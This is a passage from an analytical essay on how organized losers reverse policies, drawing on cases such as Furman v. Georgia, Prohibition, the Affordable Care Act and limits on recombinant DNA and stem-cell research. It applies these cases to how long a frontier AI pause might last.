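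Wisconsin shows why losers' first response can be misleading. In 2011 tens of thousands of people occupied or surrounded the state capitol to protest against the bill, and opponents collected enough signatures to force a recall election, which Governor Scott Walker won in June 2012. The reaction over those 16 months was one of the largest countermobilizations in recent state politics. But the law made it harder for unions to recruit members and collect dues, and four years after the recall a union leader told *The New York Times* that unions had fewer volunteers and gave candidates less money.

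Hertel-Fernandez sees no reason liberals could not use the same strategy, though in *Asymmetric Partisan Polarization, Labor Policy, and Cross-State Political Power-Building* (2019) he argues that conservative politicians have grown more comfortable with it. The strategy works best when the losers depend on something the law controls, as the unions did. *Roe*, by contrast, left its opponents with their churches, donors and legal right to protest.

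### Public opinion after gay-rights victories

Gay rights offer a good test of whether losing a policy fight makes people angrier about the issue itself, because advocates won many public victories in a short time while commentators warned that each would provoke a backlash. For *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (2016), Bishin, Hayes and colleagues ran online experiments in which some participants read about advances in gay rights, and they compared opinions before and after the Supreme Court's marriage rulings in June 2013. They found no sign that people turned against gay men and lesbians, either among the public as a whole or in groups already inclined to dislike them.

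Other researchers have found much the same. Flores and Barclay interviewed the same people before and after the 2013 rulings for *Backlash, Consensus, Legitimacy, or Polarization* (2016), and found that attitudes improved most in states that had newly allowed same-sex marriage. Tankard and Paluck (2017) found that after the Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, people came to believe that more Americans supported it, although their own views barely changed.

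There is at least one exception. Ofosu and colleagues (2019) analyzed anti-gay bias tests taken by about a million people on a research website. Bias was already declining, and it declined faster after a state legalized same-sex marriage on its own. In states where the change came only through the 2015 Supreme Court ruling, bias increased afterwards. This pattern fits the idea that people resent changes imposed by outsiders, although the participants chose to visit the website and may not represent their states. Other issues may also work differently. *Backlash to Policy Decisions* (Traunmueller 2022) reports a survey experiment on immigrants' right to demonstrate, in which liberal decisions polarized citizens.

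The evidence is strong that gay-rights victories did not turn most Americans against gay people. But these studies measured attitudes, which can't show whether the losers organized, because a movement can grow without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 4 million people in a state oppose a policy, and 1 percent of them, or 40,000, belong to a group that fights it. If the group recruits another 80,000 of these opponents, its membership triples without any change in the polls.

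After Massachusetts's highest court ruled in favor of same-sex marriage in November 2003, opponents put constitutional bans before voters in 13 states in 2004 and won every time. About 30 states had such bans by 2012. Yet support for same-sex marriage in Gallup's polls rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 60 percent in 2015. Most voters in the states that passed bans already agreed with the organizers, who therefore needed to get the question onto the ballot before opinion changed rather than win over more people.

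Bishin and colleagues' later book, *Elite-Led Mobilization and Gay Rights* (2021), argues that what looks like a public backlash is often the work of leaders and organizations that were already planning to act. Leaders who see a defeat coming have good reason to move early, because a policy is easier to block than to undo. Congress, for example, passed the Defense of Marriage Act in 1996, nearly eight years before any US state married a same-sex couple.

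### When opinion works like a thermostat

Opinion on other subjects does tend to move against the direction of policy. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), the political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared voters to a device that calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops when it is warm enough. When pollsters ask whether the government should do more or less, people's answers depend on the gap between the policy they want and the policy they have:

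Demand for more = preferred level − actual level

Suppose the average voter wants spending on a program to be 60 and it is now 50. Most people will ask for more. If the government raises it to 70, most will ask for less, even though the average voter still wants 60. Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on defense and social spending. Opinion on immigration is a more recent example. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who wanted less immigration rose from 28 percent in 2020 to 55 percent in 2024, under Biden, and fell to 30 percent in 2025, after Trump had returned to office and tightened the border.

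This differs from the backlash that Bishin and colleagues looked for, in which a policy change would lower the level of policy people prefer. A thermostatic response also doesn't require a losing side, because it can come from moderate supporters of the original change who think it has gone far enough. It should stop when policy returns to the level they want, whereas the movement against *Roe* had a fixed goal and kept going until it won.

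Support for same-sex marriage kept rising as more states allowed it, contrary to the thermostatic model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest a reason in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* (2021). They found that opinion swings back and forth on issues where the parties disagree about how much the government should do, such as spending and regulation. Opinion on the equality of women, Black Americans and gay people has moved in one direction for decades, whichever party held power.

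A frontier AI pause would resemble regulation more than an equal-rights issue, so a thermostatic response is quite likely. Once a pause was in force, fewer people would probably tell pollsters that the government should do more to slow AI, which could happen even if everyone who had supported the pause still did. To find out whether support had fallen, pollsters would have to ask whether people wanted to keep the pause.

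## How opposition becomes reversal, and how often

Organized opponents need people with legal authority, such as a majority of legislators, five Supreme Court justices or a president, to end a policy for them. The difficulty depends on which route they take.

| Route | What opponents need | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal of a statute | Majorities in both chambers of Congress, usually 60 of 100 senators to end debate, and the president's signature | In 1989 Congress repealed major parts of a Medicare expansion it had passed in 1988 |
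| New court ruling | A suitable case and a majority of judges willing to depart from the old ruling | *Dobbs* ended *Roe* in 2022 |
| Constitutional amendment | Two-thirds of both chambers and three-quarters of the states | The Twenty-first Amendment ended Prohibition in 1933 |
| Executive order | A president who disagrees with an earlier president's order | In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI |
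| Defunding | A majority for one provision of a spending bill | The Hyde Amendment stopped federal Medicaid money for most abortions |
| Exceptions | A legislature, agency or court willing to exempt some people or places | In 2012 the Supreme Court let states opt out of the Affordable Care Act's Medicaid expansion |
| Expiry | Enough votes to block a renewal | The federal ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it |

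Defunding is often easier than repeal because Congress has to pass spending bills anyway, and a president who would veto a repeal may accept a funding limit to keep the government open. Expiry is easier still, because the policy ends unless its supporters assemble a majority to renew it. Supporters of a three-year AI pause would need such a majority to extend it past the third year.

The Supreme Court rarely strikes down federal statutes. Emenaker's *Constitutional Interpretation and Congressional Overrides* counts 167 acts of Congress that the Court nullified between 1791 and 2010, fewer than one a year, although nearly 60 percent of the cases came after 1960. When the Court interprets a statute in a way that Congress dislikes, Congress can rewrite the statute. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 overrode as many as twelve decisions at once, according to Christiansen and Eskridge's *Congressional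 Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011* (2015). But when a ruling rests on the Constitution, as *Roe* did, an ordinary statute can't override it. Opponents must amend the Constitution, wait for different justices or find a new law that the existing justices will accept, as supporters of the death penalty did within four years of the ruling against them.

### Furman v. Georgia

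By 1972 the death penalty seemed to be dying out in the United States. No state had executed anyone since 1967, partly because the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF), a civil rights law group, had been fighting death sentences across the country. On June 29, 1972, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Furman v. Georgia* that the death penalty, as states then imposed it, was cruel and unusual punishment. The decision voided most of the country's death penalty laws and, according to *The Folly and Faith*, spared almost 600 lives.

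The lawyers who won *Furman* thought they had ended executions for good. *Recapturing the Spirit of Furman* (Sarat 1998) quotes the LDF's Jack Greenberg as saying, "There will no longer be any more capital punishment in the United States." Many outside commentators agreed. But only two of the five justices in the majority thought the death penalty was always unconstitutional. The other three objected to how arbitrarily juries imposed it. One of them, Justice Potter Stewart, compared receiving a death sentence to being struck by lightning. A state might therefore satisfy these three justices by giving its juries clearer rules.

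*Social Movement Lessons from the US Anti-Death Penalty Movement* (Harris 2020) reports that members of five state legislatures announced plans for new death penalty laws within a day of the ruling. In November, California voters restored the death penalty in their state with 67.5 percent of the vote, and Florida passed a new law in December. By 1976, 35 states had new death penalty laws. Most of the resistance came from states that had used the death penalty often, especially in the South, where officials had learned from fighting school desegregation that they could delay or weaken a Supreme Court ruling.

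Harris finds some complacency among the activists, funders and politicians who might otherwise have fought harder in California. The ACLU took over opposing the new state laws, but volunteers directed the project until 1978. One complained that many members thought the project "can slide until the issue is before the Supreme Court again."

This weakness differs from demobilization, because the LDF and the ACLU had won in court with lawyers borrowed from other civil rights work, and there was no large membership to demobilize afterwards. Harris concludes that a narrow focus on litigation can discourage a grassroots movement from forming. Opponents of the death penalty did not found their national coalition until 1976, the year they lost.

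Public opinion also moved against the winners. In Gallup polls, support for the death penalty for murder stayed between 49 and 54 percent from 1967 to March 1972. It then rose to 57 percent that November, 66 percent in April 1976 and 80 percent in 1994. Rising crime could also explain the increase. One study of survey data found a significant change in opinion after *Furman* but not after two later death penalty rulings. Another, which controlled for seven other factors, found that both the *Furman* years and the murder rate mattered. The ruling probably explains much of the jump in 1972, because crime had also been rising during the previous five years, when support was flat. It doesn't explain the later increase well, because most of that came after the Court had given the death penalty's supporters what they wanted.

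The Court did so on July 2, 1976, in *Gregg v. Georgia* and its companion cases. The justices upheld Georgia's new law 7–2 and rejected mandatory death sentences 5–4 (The Marshall Project, 2016). Only one member of the *Furman* majority had left the Court. Stewart and Byron White, who had voted to strike down the old laws, voted to uphold the new one.

The state laws helped produce this result by giving the justices a procedure to approve and evidence of public standards. Whether a punishment is "cruel and unusual" depends partly on society's current standards, and the syllabus to the Supreme Court's *Gregg v. Georgia* opinion cites the new statutes from Congress and at least 35 states as a sign of those standards. Justice Thurgood Marshall conceded in his dissent that the new laws had a significant bearing on whether Americans found the penalty acceptable. The laws also left the LDF with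 an awkward choice. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Death Penalty's Strange Career* explains that if its lawyers attacked the new procedures too, they would seem to be saying that no procedure could ever be good enough, an argument only two justices had accepted in 1972.

*Gregg* did not formally overrule *Furman*. The old laws stayed void, and states still could not impose the penalty arbitrarily. But executions resumed in 1977, so opponents of the death penalty had lost the part of their victory that mattered most to them. Sarat describes how the Court later made it harder for prisoners to challenge their sentences in federal court, and how Congress in the 1990s restricted those challenges further and stopped funding organizations that defended people on death row.

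Since then, the death penalty opponents who lost *Gregg* have recovered a good deal without the Court's help. Steiker and Steiker (2026) report in *Capital Punishment at a Constitutional Crossroads* that executions peaked at 98 in 1999 and averaged 27 a year in the decade before 2022, although they rose substantially in 2025. New death sentences fell from 151 in 2003 to 21 in 2022, and eleven states abolished the penalty over those years. Better defense work and difficulty getting lethal injection drugs account for much of the decline.

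Shortly before Britain's Parliament abolished the death penalty in 1969, a poll found that 85 percent of respondents wanted to keep it. Parliament voted 13 times between then and 1994 on bringing it back, and rejected it every time. Canada's Parliament abolished the death penalty in 1976 and refused to restore it in 1987, again against majority opinion. These cases complicate a common explanation for *Furman*'s short life, set out in *Little Furmans Everywhere* (2022), that courts can't get far ahead of elected officials on a heated issue. The British and Canadian policies were at least as far ahead of the public as *Furman* was. But their opponents had to persuade one national parliament, while opponents of *Furman* could try fifty state legislatures and, in some states, go straight to the voters.

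### Prohibition

The Eighteenth Amendment, which banned making, transporting and selling alcohol, was repealed in 1933, though it had seemed to have the strongest protection available. No amendment had ever been repealed, and as few as 13 of the 48 states could block an attempt. In 1930, Senator Morris Sheppard of Texas, one of its sponsors, said that repeal had as much chance as a hummingbird had of flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail.

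*Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan, 2025) traces part of the trouble to how the Prohibition amendment passed. The campaign had been gaining states for years but had stalled nationally until the United States entered the First World War. The war made grain more valuable and let campaigners portray the mostly German American brewers as disloyal. The states ratified the amendment in 13 months. The paper argues that a crisis can produce laws that would not pass in normal times, and that opposition often revives after the crisis ends. A frontier AI pause adopted just after a frightening accident could have the same weakness.

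Prohibition was eroding well before repeal was possible. The Eighteenth Amendment relied on federal and state governments to enforce it together, an arrangement that about three dozen members of Congress had correctly warned would fail. Nearly every state passed an enforcement law, but many then left the work to federal agents. In 1926 state legislatures set aside eight times as much money for fish and game laws as for Prohibition. New York repealed its enforcement law in 1923, and Nevada, Montana and Wisconsin followed later in the decade.

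Prohibition's defenders were also getting weaker. The Anti-Saloon League raised less money after 1920 than it had while campaigning for Prohibition. It was divided over whether to emphasize enforcement or education, with Wayne Wheeler, its chief lobbyist, leading the enforcement side and Ernest Cherrington leading the education side. After Wheeler died in 1927, Bishop James Cannon became the best-known dry leader, but he was soon fighting accusations that he had gambled on stocks and misused campaign money. Some large donors also changed their minds, including John D. Rockefeller Jr., whose family had given heavily to the League and who came out for repeal in June 1932.

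The Association Against the Prohibition Amendment had few members for most of the 1920s, but some of them were very rich. Pierre, Irénée and Lammot du Pont and John Raskob, an executive at both DuPont and General Motors, paid for much of its work. They disliked federal control over private life, and some also hoped that liquor taxes would let the government cut income taxes. Raskob became chairman of the Democratic National Committee in 1928 and used the position to push the party toward repeal.

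Pauline Sabin could claim to speak for ordinary families, which the association could not easily do. She was a prominent Republican who had first supported Prohibition because she thought it would be good for her sons, and in 1929 she founded the Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform. By its own count, the group had more than a million members within a few years. Joining took little commitment, but the group made it hard for dry leaders to keep saying that American women were on their side.

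Historians have good reason to doubt that these groups could have won without the Depression. Voters elected large dry majorities to Congress in 1928, and in March 1929 Congress raised the maximum sentence for a first offense to five years in prison. After the economy collapsed, jobs and tax revenue were scarce, and a legal liquor industry could provide both. Voters in Massachusetts, Illinois and Rhode Island backed the wet side in 1930, and voters in eleven more states did so in 1932. The Democrats, whose platform called for repeal, won the White House and Congress that November. Mayhew and Yan call the causal story "cloudy" but find the Depression's role compelling.

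The Depression probably explains when Prohibition was repealed better than it explains why people opposed it. New York had abandoned enforcement six years before the stock market crash, and its voters had backed the wet side in 1926. Without the crash, Prohibition might have stayed in the Constitution for many more years as a rule that the cities ignored. Groups campaigning for repeal made sure that a major party was committed to it when the crisis came. Lawyers allied with them had also prepared a plan for elected state conventions to ratify the new amendment, which bypassed legislatures where rural dry districts were overrepresented. The conventions ratified it in less than ten months.

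### The Affordable Care Act

The campaign against the Affordable Care Act began with more advantages than the campaign against Prohibition did. In surveys from 2010 and 2011, the law was unpopular with majorities in 35 states. Officials in 26 states sued to have it declared unconstitutional. Voters in Missouri, Oklahoma and Arizona passed measures against its individual mandate, the requirement to have insurance or pay a penalty. Congress had expected most states to set up their own insurance marketplaces, but only 14 did. The Supreme Court made the Medicaid expansion optional in 2012, and three years later 22 states were still refusing it. Some states also obstructed the "navigators" who helped people sign up.

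The House first voted to repeal the law in January 2011, according to the National Partnership's *Timeline of Attempts to Repeal the Affordable Care Act (ACA)*, and the Senate voted the bill down. *Congress in Reverse*, a 2020 book by the political scientists Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, counts more than fifty symbolic votes over the next six years. These votes could not repeal the law because Democrats controlled the Senate until 2015 and President Obama could veto any bill that passed after that. In 2017 Republicans controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency. The House passed a repeal bill in May by 217 votes to 213. In July the Senate rejected a much narrower one by 51 votes to 49, with three Republicans joining all the Democrats.

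Opponents did remove pieces of the law:

- The Supreme Court ended the requirement that states expand Medicaid (2012).
- Congress repealed a long-term care insurance program before it opened (2013).
- It cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero (2017).
- It abolished a board meant to hold down Medicare spending (2018).
- It repealed taxes on medical devices, insurers and expensive employer health plans (2019).

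Opponents had attacked the penalty more than any other part of the law. The insurance markets survived without it, though economists had expected them to suffer badly. Several of the taxes had helped pay for the law, and their repeal pleased industries that might otherwise have wanted the whole law gone.

In 2025, Republicans weakened the Affordable Care Act by cutting its funding and letting subsidies expire. *Republicans Try Once Again to Repeal Obamacare* (Goddard 2025) quotes a *Washington Post* report on proposals, which Republicans were not calling a repeal, that would have left 10.7 million fewer people using the marketplaces and Medicaid. The budget law they passed in July required states to impose work requirements on most adults covered by the Medicaid expansion, starting by January 2027. The temporary increase in marketplace subsidies that Democrats had enacted in 2021 lapsed at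 the end of 2025. House Republicans split openly over the subsidies that December, according to Brookings' *Obamacare's popularity is the Republicans' problem*, but opponents did not need to pass anything to end them. At the start of 2026, the marketplaces, the protections for people with existing illnesses and the Medicaid expansion were still in force, but with less federal money and new obstacles to coverage.

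The law's core lasted partly because people and hospitals had come to depend on it. By early 2024 forty states had accepted the Medicaid expansion, and in Idaho, Nebraska, Utah and Maine voters had approved it by ballot. To repeal the law, Republican members of Congress from such states would have had to take coverage from their own constituents. Mayhew and Yan find that, among House Republicans who ran again in 2018, the twenty who had voted against repeal did better than those who had voted for it, after controlling for other factors.

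The other reason is that countermobilization had united opponents against the law without settling what should replace it. While Obama was president, Republicans could vote for repeal without committing to an alternative. In 2017 a repeal would have taken effect, so they had to choose between going back to the rules of 2009 and writing a replacement. Some wanted no federal role at all, and others wanted to keep the Medicaid money.

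Opponents can unseat the politicians who passed a policy even when the policy survives. Democrats who voted for the law in 2010 lost ground relative to the 39 House Democrats whom Mayhew and Yan name as having voted against it, and the party lost its House majority for eight years.

### How often Congress undoes major laws

These three cases ended differently, and none of them can show what usually happens. To find that out, researchers have followed large sets of laws over time.

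Ragusa started with political scientist David Mayhew's list of landmark laws from 1951 to 2006. LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010) explains that he then used a legal database to track later repeals of each law. According to Good Authority, he counted a law as repealed if Congress removed at least one major provision. That is a much lower bar than repealing the entire law, which he describes as rare throughout US history.

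The risk of repeal rises for about ten years after a law passes and then declines. LegBranch's *Handicapping the GOP’s Prospects of Repealing Obamacare in the 114th Congress* (2015) puts it at 4 percent after about forty years. If that figure is for a single two-year Congress, as the chart behind it implies, the risk is roughly 2 percent a year. Ragusa attributes the early rise to lawmakers seeing a law's flaws as agencies put it into effect, and the later decline to people and institutions having adapted to it. He predicted in 2015 that the Affordable Care Act would be in most danger between 2017 and 2020, and the serious attempt at repeal did come in 2017.

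A second dataset, from Birkhead and Ragusa's *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (2015), contains 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, an average of 1.3 per two-year Congress. Mayhew's list of landmark laws averages about a dozen per Congress since the Second World War. The two counts cover different periods and use different definitions, but Congress passes major laws far more often than it repeals them. Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* also finds that among bills introduced over a 60-year period, repeals were less likely to pass than new laws, amendments, spending bills or renewals of existing programs.

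He gives several reasons. The sponsors of a new law can win votes by adding things that other members want, while a repeal offers only a return to the old rules. People who benefit from a law would usually lose more from its repeal than each taxpayer would gain. The party that passed the law will also defend it as an achievement, even if it has flaws.

LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation* (2015) shows that repeals cluster when the majority party is united and has just returned to power after a long time in the minority. Each of these conditions mattered more than whether one party controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency. Republicans met both conditions after the 1994 elections, when they won both chambers for the first time in four decades. Over the next few years they repealed the national speed limit, the main cash welfare program and parts of the Glass–Steagall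 banking law.

The theory did less well in 2025. Republicans had controlled the House before the election, so they were not newly returned to power. Ragusa thought the clean-energy subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act had a good chance of surviving because so many Republican districts were receiving the money. That July, Congress ended many of the subsidies ahead of schedule. He also expected the semiconductor subsidies to survive, and they did much better, with Congress increasing the tax credit for building chip factories. One wrong forecast doesn't refute a statistical pattern, but it is a reason not to rely on beneficiaries who have had only three years to get used to a benefit.

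Two other studies look at broader kinds of change. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, ask why Congress leaves some significant laws alone and soon alters others. They argue that the answer depends partly on conditions when the law passed, including whether one party controlled both Congress and the presidency and how much the House and Senate differed politically. The changes they study can strengthen a law as well as weaken it, so a high rate of amendment would not mean that opponents were winning. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003 and found that Congress restructured, resized and ended programs fairly often. A program was at greater risk when the parties' strength in Congress had shifted since its creation. Programs are easier to end than landmark laws because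 most are small and need new money every year.

This research shows that party control and party unity matter a great deal, though none of it measures how hard the losers organized. The three cases fit this finding. Opponents of Prohibition succeeded after winning over the Democrats, and opponents of the Affordable Care Act failed when the Republicans split. A movement may do more to bring about a repeal by changing what a party wants than by lobbying the current Congress.

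### Why famous reversals mislead

Studying only reversals can make organized opposition look more successful than it is. Suppose a hypothetical country has 100 landmark wins. The losers organize strongly against 40 of them and eventually reverse 10. They do little about the other 60, and all of those survive. Organized losers therefore prevail 25 percent of the time, and 10 percent of all the wins are reversed. But someone who studies only the 10 reversals will find strong opposition every time and may conclude that organized losers usually prevail.

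A fairer method is to choose cases by how hard the losers fought, whether or not they won repeal. Mayhew and Yan come close to this by counting *New York Times* articles that mentioned both "Congress" and "repeal" to find the biggest domestic repeal drives since 1900. The three that stood out were against Prohibition, the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 and the Affordable Care Act, and only the drive against Prohibition succeeded. One of the largest spikes in the count came from a foreign policy fight in 1939, when Congress repealed the Neutrality Act's embargo on selling arms to countries at war. Including it raises the success rate from one in three to two in four. With so few cases, the true rate could be far from either figure.

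The Taft–Hartley Act survived more than thirty years of opposition from unions, which were wealthy, organized and backed by a major party. Section 14(b) of the act lets states ban contracts that require workers to join a union. Unions were near the height of their power when the act passed, and the Democratic Party called for repeal of all or part of it in nine platforms between 1948 and 1980. Democrats tried to repeal the whole law in 1949 and section 14(b) in 1965, and failed both times. By 2023, 26 states had bans under section 14(b).

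Failed campaigns in the states are even easier to miss. After Minnesota abolished the death penalty in 1911, legislators introduced a bill every year for 14 years to restore it, and none became law. Eight other states that abolished it in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries later brought it back. Anyone who remembered only those eight would overestimate how likely Minnesota was to do the same.

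Including cases that nobody wanted to fight about can also make reversal look too rare. *The Hazards of Precedent* examined about 50,000 opinions of the Illinois Supreme Court from 1819 to 2005 and estimated that courts eventually overrule around 1 percent of them. Most of those opinions settled narrow disputes with no organized losing side. The most useful comparison for an AI pause would be a large set of contested policies whose opponents had money and allies, whether or not those opponents won, but nobody seems to have assembled one.

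### How a yearly risk accumulates

Small yearly risks add up, as the earlier example of a 2 percent risk showed. If the risk is p each year and stays constant, the chance that the policy falls within n years is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the policy has a 5 percent risk of falling each year, its chance of surviving three years is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 percent. Its chance of falling is therefore about 14 percent within three years and about 40 percent within ten.

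| Yearly risk | Reversed within 3 years | Reversed within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% |

This is arithmetic, not an estimate for an AI pause or any other policy. The studies of Congress contain no yearly figure that fits a pause, because they mostly count single provisions lost from laws of every kind.

The same calculation works across different routes to reversal. Suppose a policy faces a 2 percent yearly risk of reversal by Congress, 2 percent by the courts and 1 percent by the president, and that these risks are independent. The combined yearly risk is about 4.9 percent. If supporters eliminated the risk from the courts, the policy would still face a yearly risk of about 3 percent.

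A constant rate is also unrealistic. If Ragusa is right that the risk of reversal rises over a law's first decade, the yearly risk might start at 1 percent and rise by one point a year to 10 percent. The chance of reversal within ten years would then be 43 percent, close to that for a constant 5 percent rate. But the chance within three years would be 6 percent, less than half of what the constant rate gives. A policy designed to last three years might therefore expire before its opponents were ready to reverse it.

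Elections make the risk of reversal even more uneven over time. Repealing the Affordable Care Act was nearly impossible while Obama could veto it, but six months after he left office, a repeal bill failed in the Senate by one vote. An average over those years would describe neither period well. For a short pause, the date of the next election could matter more than the average yearly risk.

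## When scientists, patients and companies opposed limits on research

Most of *Roe*'s opponents had no job or investment at stake. The losers from a frontier AI pause would be researchers who want to continue their work, companies and investors who expect to profit from it, and people who hope it will help them. Three limits on biological research had losers more like these: the limits on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, on human embryonic stem cells from 2001, and, from 2014, on experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous.

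### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was preparing to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist phoned to warn him of the danger, and Berg put off that part of the work. Within two years a new enzyme had made such combinations much easier.

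In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The moratorium was voluntary, and the committee wanted it to last until scientists understood the hazards better or could contain them.

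The biologists who called the moratorium were among those who had to stop work, and some soon regretted it. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide what should come next. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts how James Watson, who had helped start the moratorium, called for its end on the second day, and how a colleague demanded to know what had changed in six months. On the last morning an overwhelming majority agreed that "the pause is over" and that work should resume with safeguards. Four or five people, including Watson, voted against the final statement. Science for the People, a group of critics that included molecular biologists, had sent a letter asking the meeting to keep the moratorium until the public had a say, but the participants never formally discussed it.

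The moratorium had lasted seven months. The day after it ended, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules. In mid-1976 NIH issued full guidelines, which required more secure laboratories for experiments that seemed more hazardous. Researchers who ignored them could lose their federal grants. By then the argument had spread to city councils, state legislatures and Congress. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a federal commission that would license laboratories, send inspectors and, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, fine violators up to $10,000 a day.

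Biologists who had disagreed at Asilomar now had a common opponent. At the 1974 meeting that produced the moratorium, Norton Zinder had said, as Berg remembered it, that if the group "had any guts at all" it would tell people not to do these experiments. Three years later, Zinder lobbied New York's governor to veto a restrictive state bill. The governor vetoed it in the summer of 1977, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). Universities lobbied in Washington too. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that a House chairman asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a new version of the House bill, and another chairman then replaced that version with his own.

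None of the federal bills became law. Lobbying probably helped to stop them, but disagreements among their supporters also hurt their chances. The House version would have overridden stricter local rules, while Kennedy wanted cities to keep the power to set them. Xconomy also blames a feud between the two House chairmen.

The evidence had changed as well. At a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut infection. NIH first relaxed the rules substantially at the end of 1978. In 1980 and 1981 it considered proposals to abolish the oversight committee and make the guidelines voluntary. Some of the people behind those proposals had organized Asilomar. NIH kept the committee but loosened the rules much further in the early 1980s.

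LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the committee, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the committee delayed the research by two or three years at most. He thinks the rules relaxed slowly partly because the 1976 guidelines included no clear procedure for revising them, so any proposed change could look like a violation. Successors to those guidelines are still in force. NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk work.

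Berg and his colleagues stayed deeply involved, so this was not demobilization in the usual sense, but several of them came to think that the limits had gone too far or were no longer necessary. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* reports that Berg still stood by the original call on television in March 1977, saying that "in that time and place it was the right thing to do". Supporters of a precautionary limit can change sides without admitting a mistake, because they wanted it only while the danger was unknown.

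### Embryonic stem cells

Embryonic stem cells can develop into almost any tissue, and researchers hoped to use them against diabetes, Parkinson's disease and other illnesses. Obtaining them destroys an embryo a few days old, which the anti-abortion side opposes. On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on these cells to cell lines (colonies that keep renewing themselves) that already existed by then. The anti-abortion side had won most of what it wanted. Researchers, universities, patient groups and biotechnology investors had lost, but the limit applied only to federal money, so they could look for funding elsewhere.

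In California, the state legislature blocked a plan to spend $1 billion on stem cell research. Robert Klein, a real estate developer whose son had diabetes and whose mother had Alzheimer's disease, then took up the cause and led the campaign for Proposition 71, a November 2004 ballot measure that let the state borrow $3 billion for the research over ten years. With interest, the cost would come to about $6 billion. Klein gave roughly $3 million of his own money to the campaign. Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 71 (2004)* also lists the venture capitalist John Doerr among the supporters, and leaders of national diabetes, cancer and Parkinson's groups signed the official argument for the measure.

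By the end of August the campaign had reported more than $10.7 million in donations and its opponents $75,000, according to California Healthline's *Campaigns for, Against Measure To Fund Stem Cell Research*. Kaiser Daily Women's Health Policy Report's *California Voters Divided in Support of Ballot Measure* (2004) cited a poll that month that found voters almost evenly divided. In November voters approved the measure by 59 percent to 41, on the same day Bush won re-election.

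The money may have persuaded many voters, but they also heard little from the other side. Oransky, in *California OKs stem cell measure*, noted how little organized opposition there had been, even though the state was running a deficit. Scientific American described the opponents as a mix of moral objectors and people worried about the state's finances. The anti-abortion side, which had won in Washington three years earlier, did little to oppose the measure in California. It was also trying to re-elect a president that fall, and California was an unpromising state. Opponents fought harder after the vote, when their lawsuits kept the state from selling most of the bonds until 2007.

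The vote also put pressure on other states. According to California Healthline's *Approval of Measure To Fund Stem Cell Research Examined*, a Harvard stem cell researcher said "I'm jealous", and people in Massachusetts worried about their state's position in the field. New Jersey had set aside $6.5 million for an institute that May. States that wanted a biotechnology industry now had a reason to spend, though those that shared Bush's moral objections could ignore the competition.

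California's money did not change the federal rule, so the coalition kept lobbying Congress. Both chambers passed a bill to lift the limit, but Bush vetoed it in July 2006, the first veto of his presidency. The House fell about 50 votes short of the two-thirds it needed to override him. Bush vetoed a second bill in June 2007. Both presidential nominees in 2008, John McCain and Barack Obama, had voted to lift the limit. Obama lifted it by executive order in March 2009, seven years and seven months after Bush announced it.

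The limit's defenders lost because their opponents had won over politicians in both parties, and because a president who agreed with those opponents could end the policy alone. New science doesn't explain that reversal. In 2007 researchers had learned to turn ordinary human skin cells into cells that behave much like embryonic ones, which weakened the case for using embryos and, if anything, should have helped the limit's defenders.

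The coalition did not disband after 2009. When California's research agency began to run out of money, Klein led a second campaign, for Proposition 14 in 2020. It raised $19.73 million, of which he gave $8.08 million, according to Ballotpedia's *California Stem Cell Research Institute Bond Initiative (2020)*. Voters narrowly approved another $5.5 billion. Proposition 71 had created laboratories and jobs that depended on state funding, much as the Affordable Care Act gave hospitals a reason to defend that law. But Klein provided about 40 percent of the campaign's money, so the coalition might be more fragile than its success suggests.

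The federal policy is less secure. In January 2026 NIH (2026) stopped reviewing new embryonic cell lines while it considered how far other kinds of cells could replace them. Researchers may keep using the 503 lines it has already approved. NIH said that applications had been declining and that it had last approved a line in December 2023, so the immediate effect on research is probably small. Both sides still responded. The international society of stem cell scientists, which has almost 5,000 members, urged NIH to lift the pause, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*. Louttit (2026), in *Public Comment*, written for the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, urged NIH to stop funding work on embryonic cells altogether. That would go further than the limits Bush set in 2001, which opponents of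 the research lost in 2009.

### Gain-of-function research

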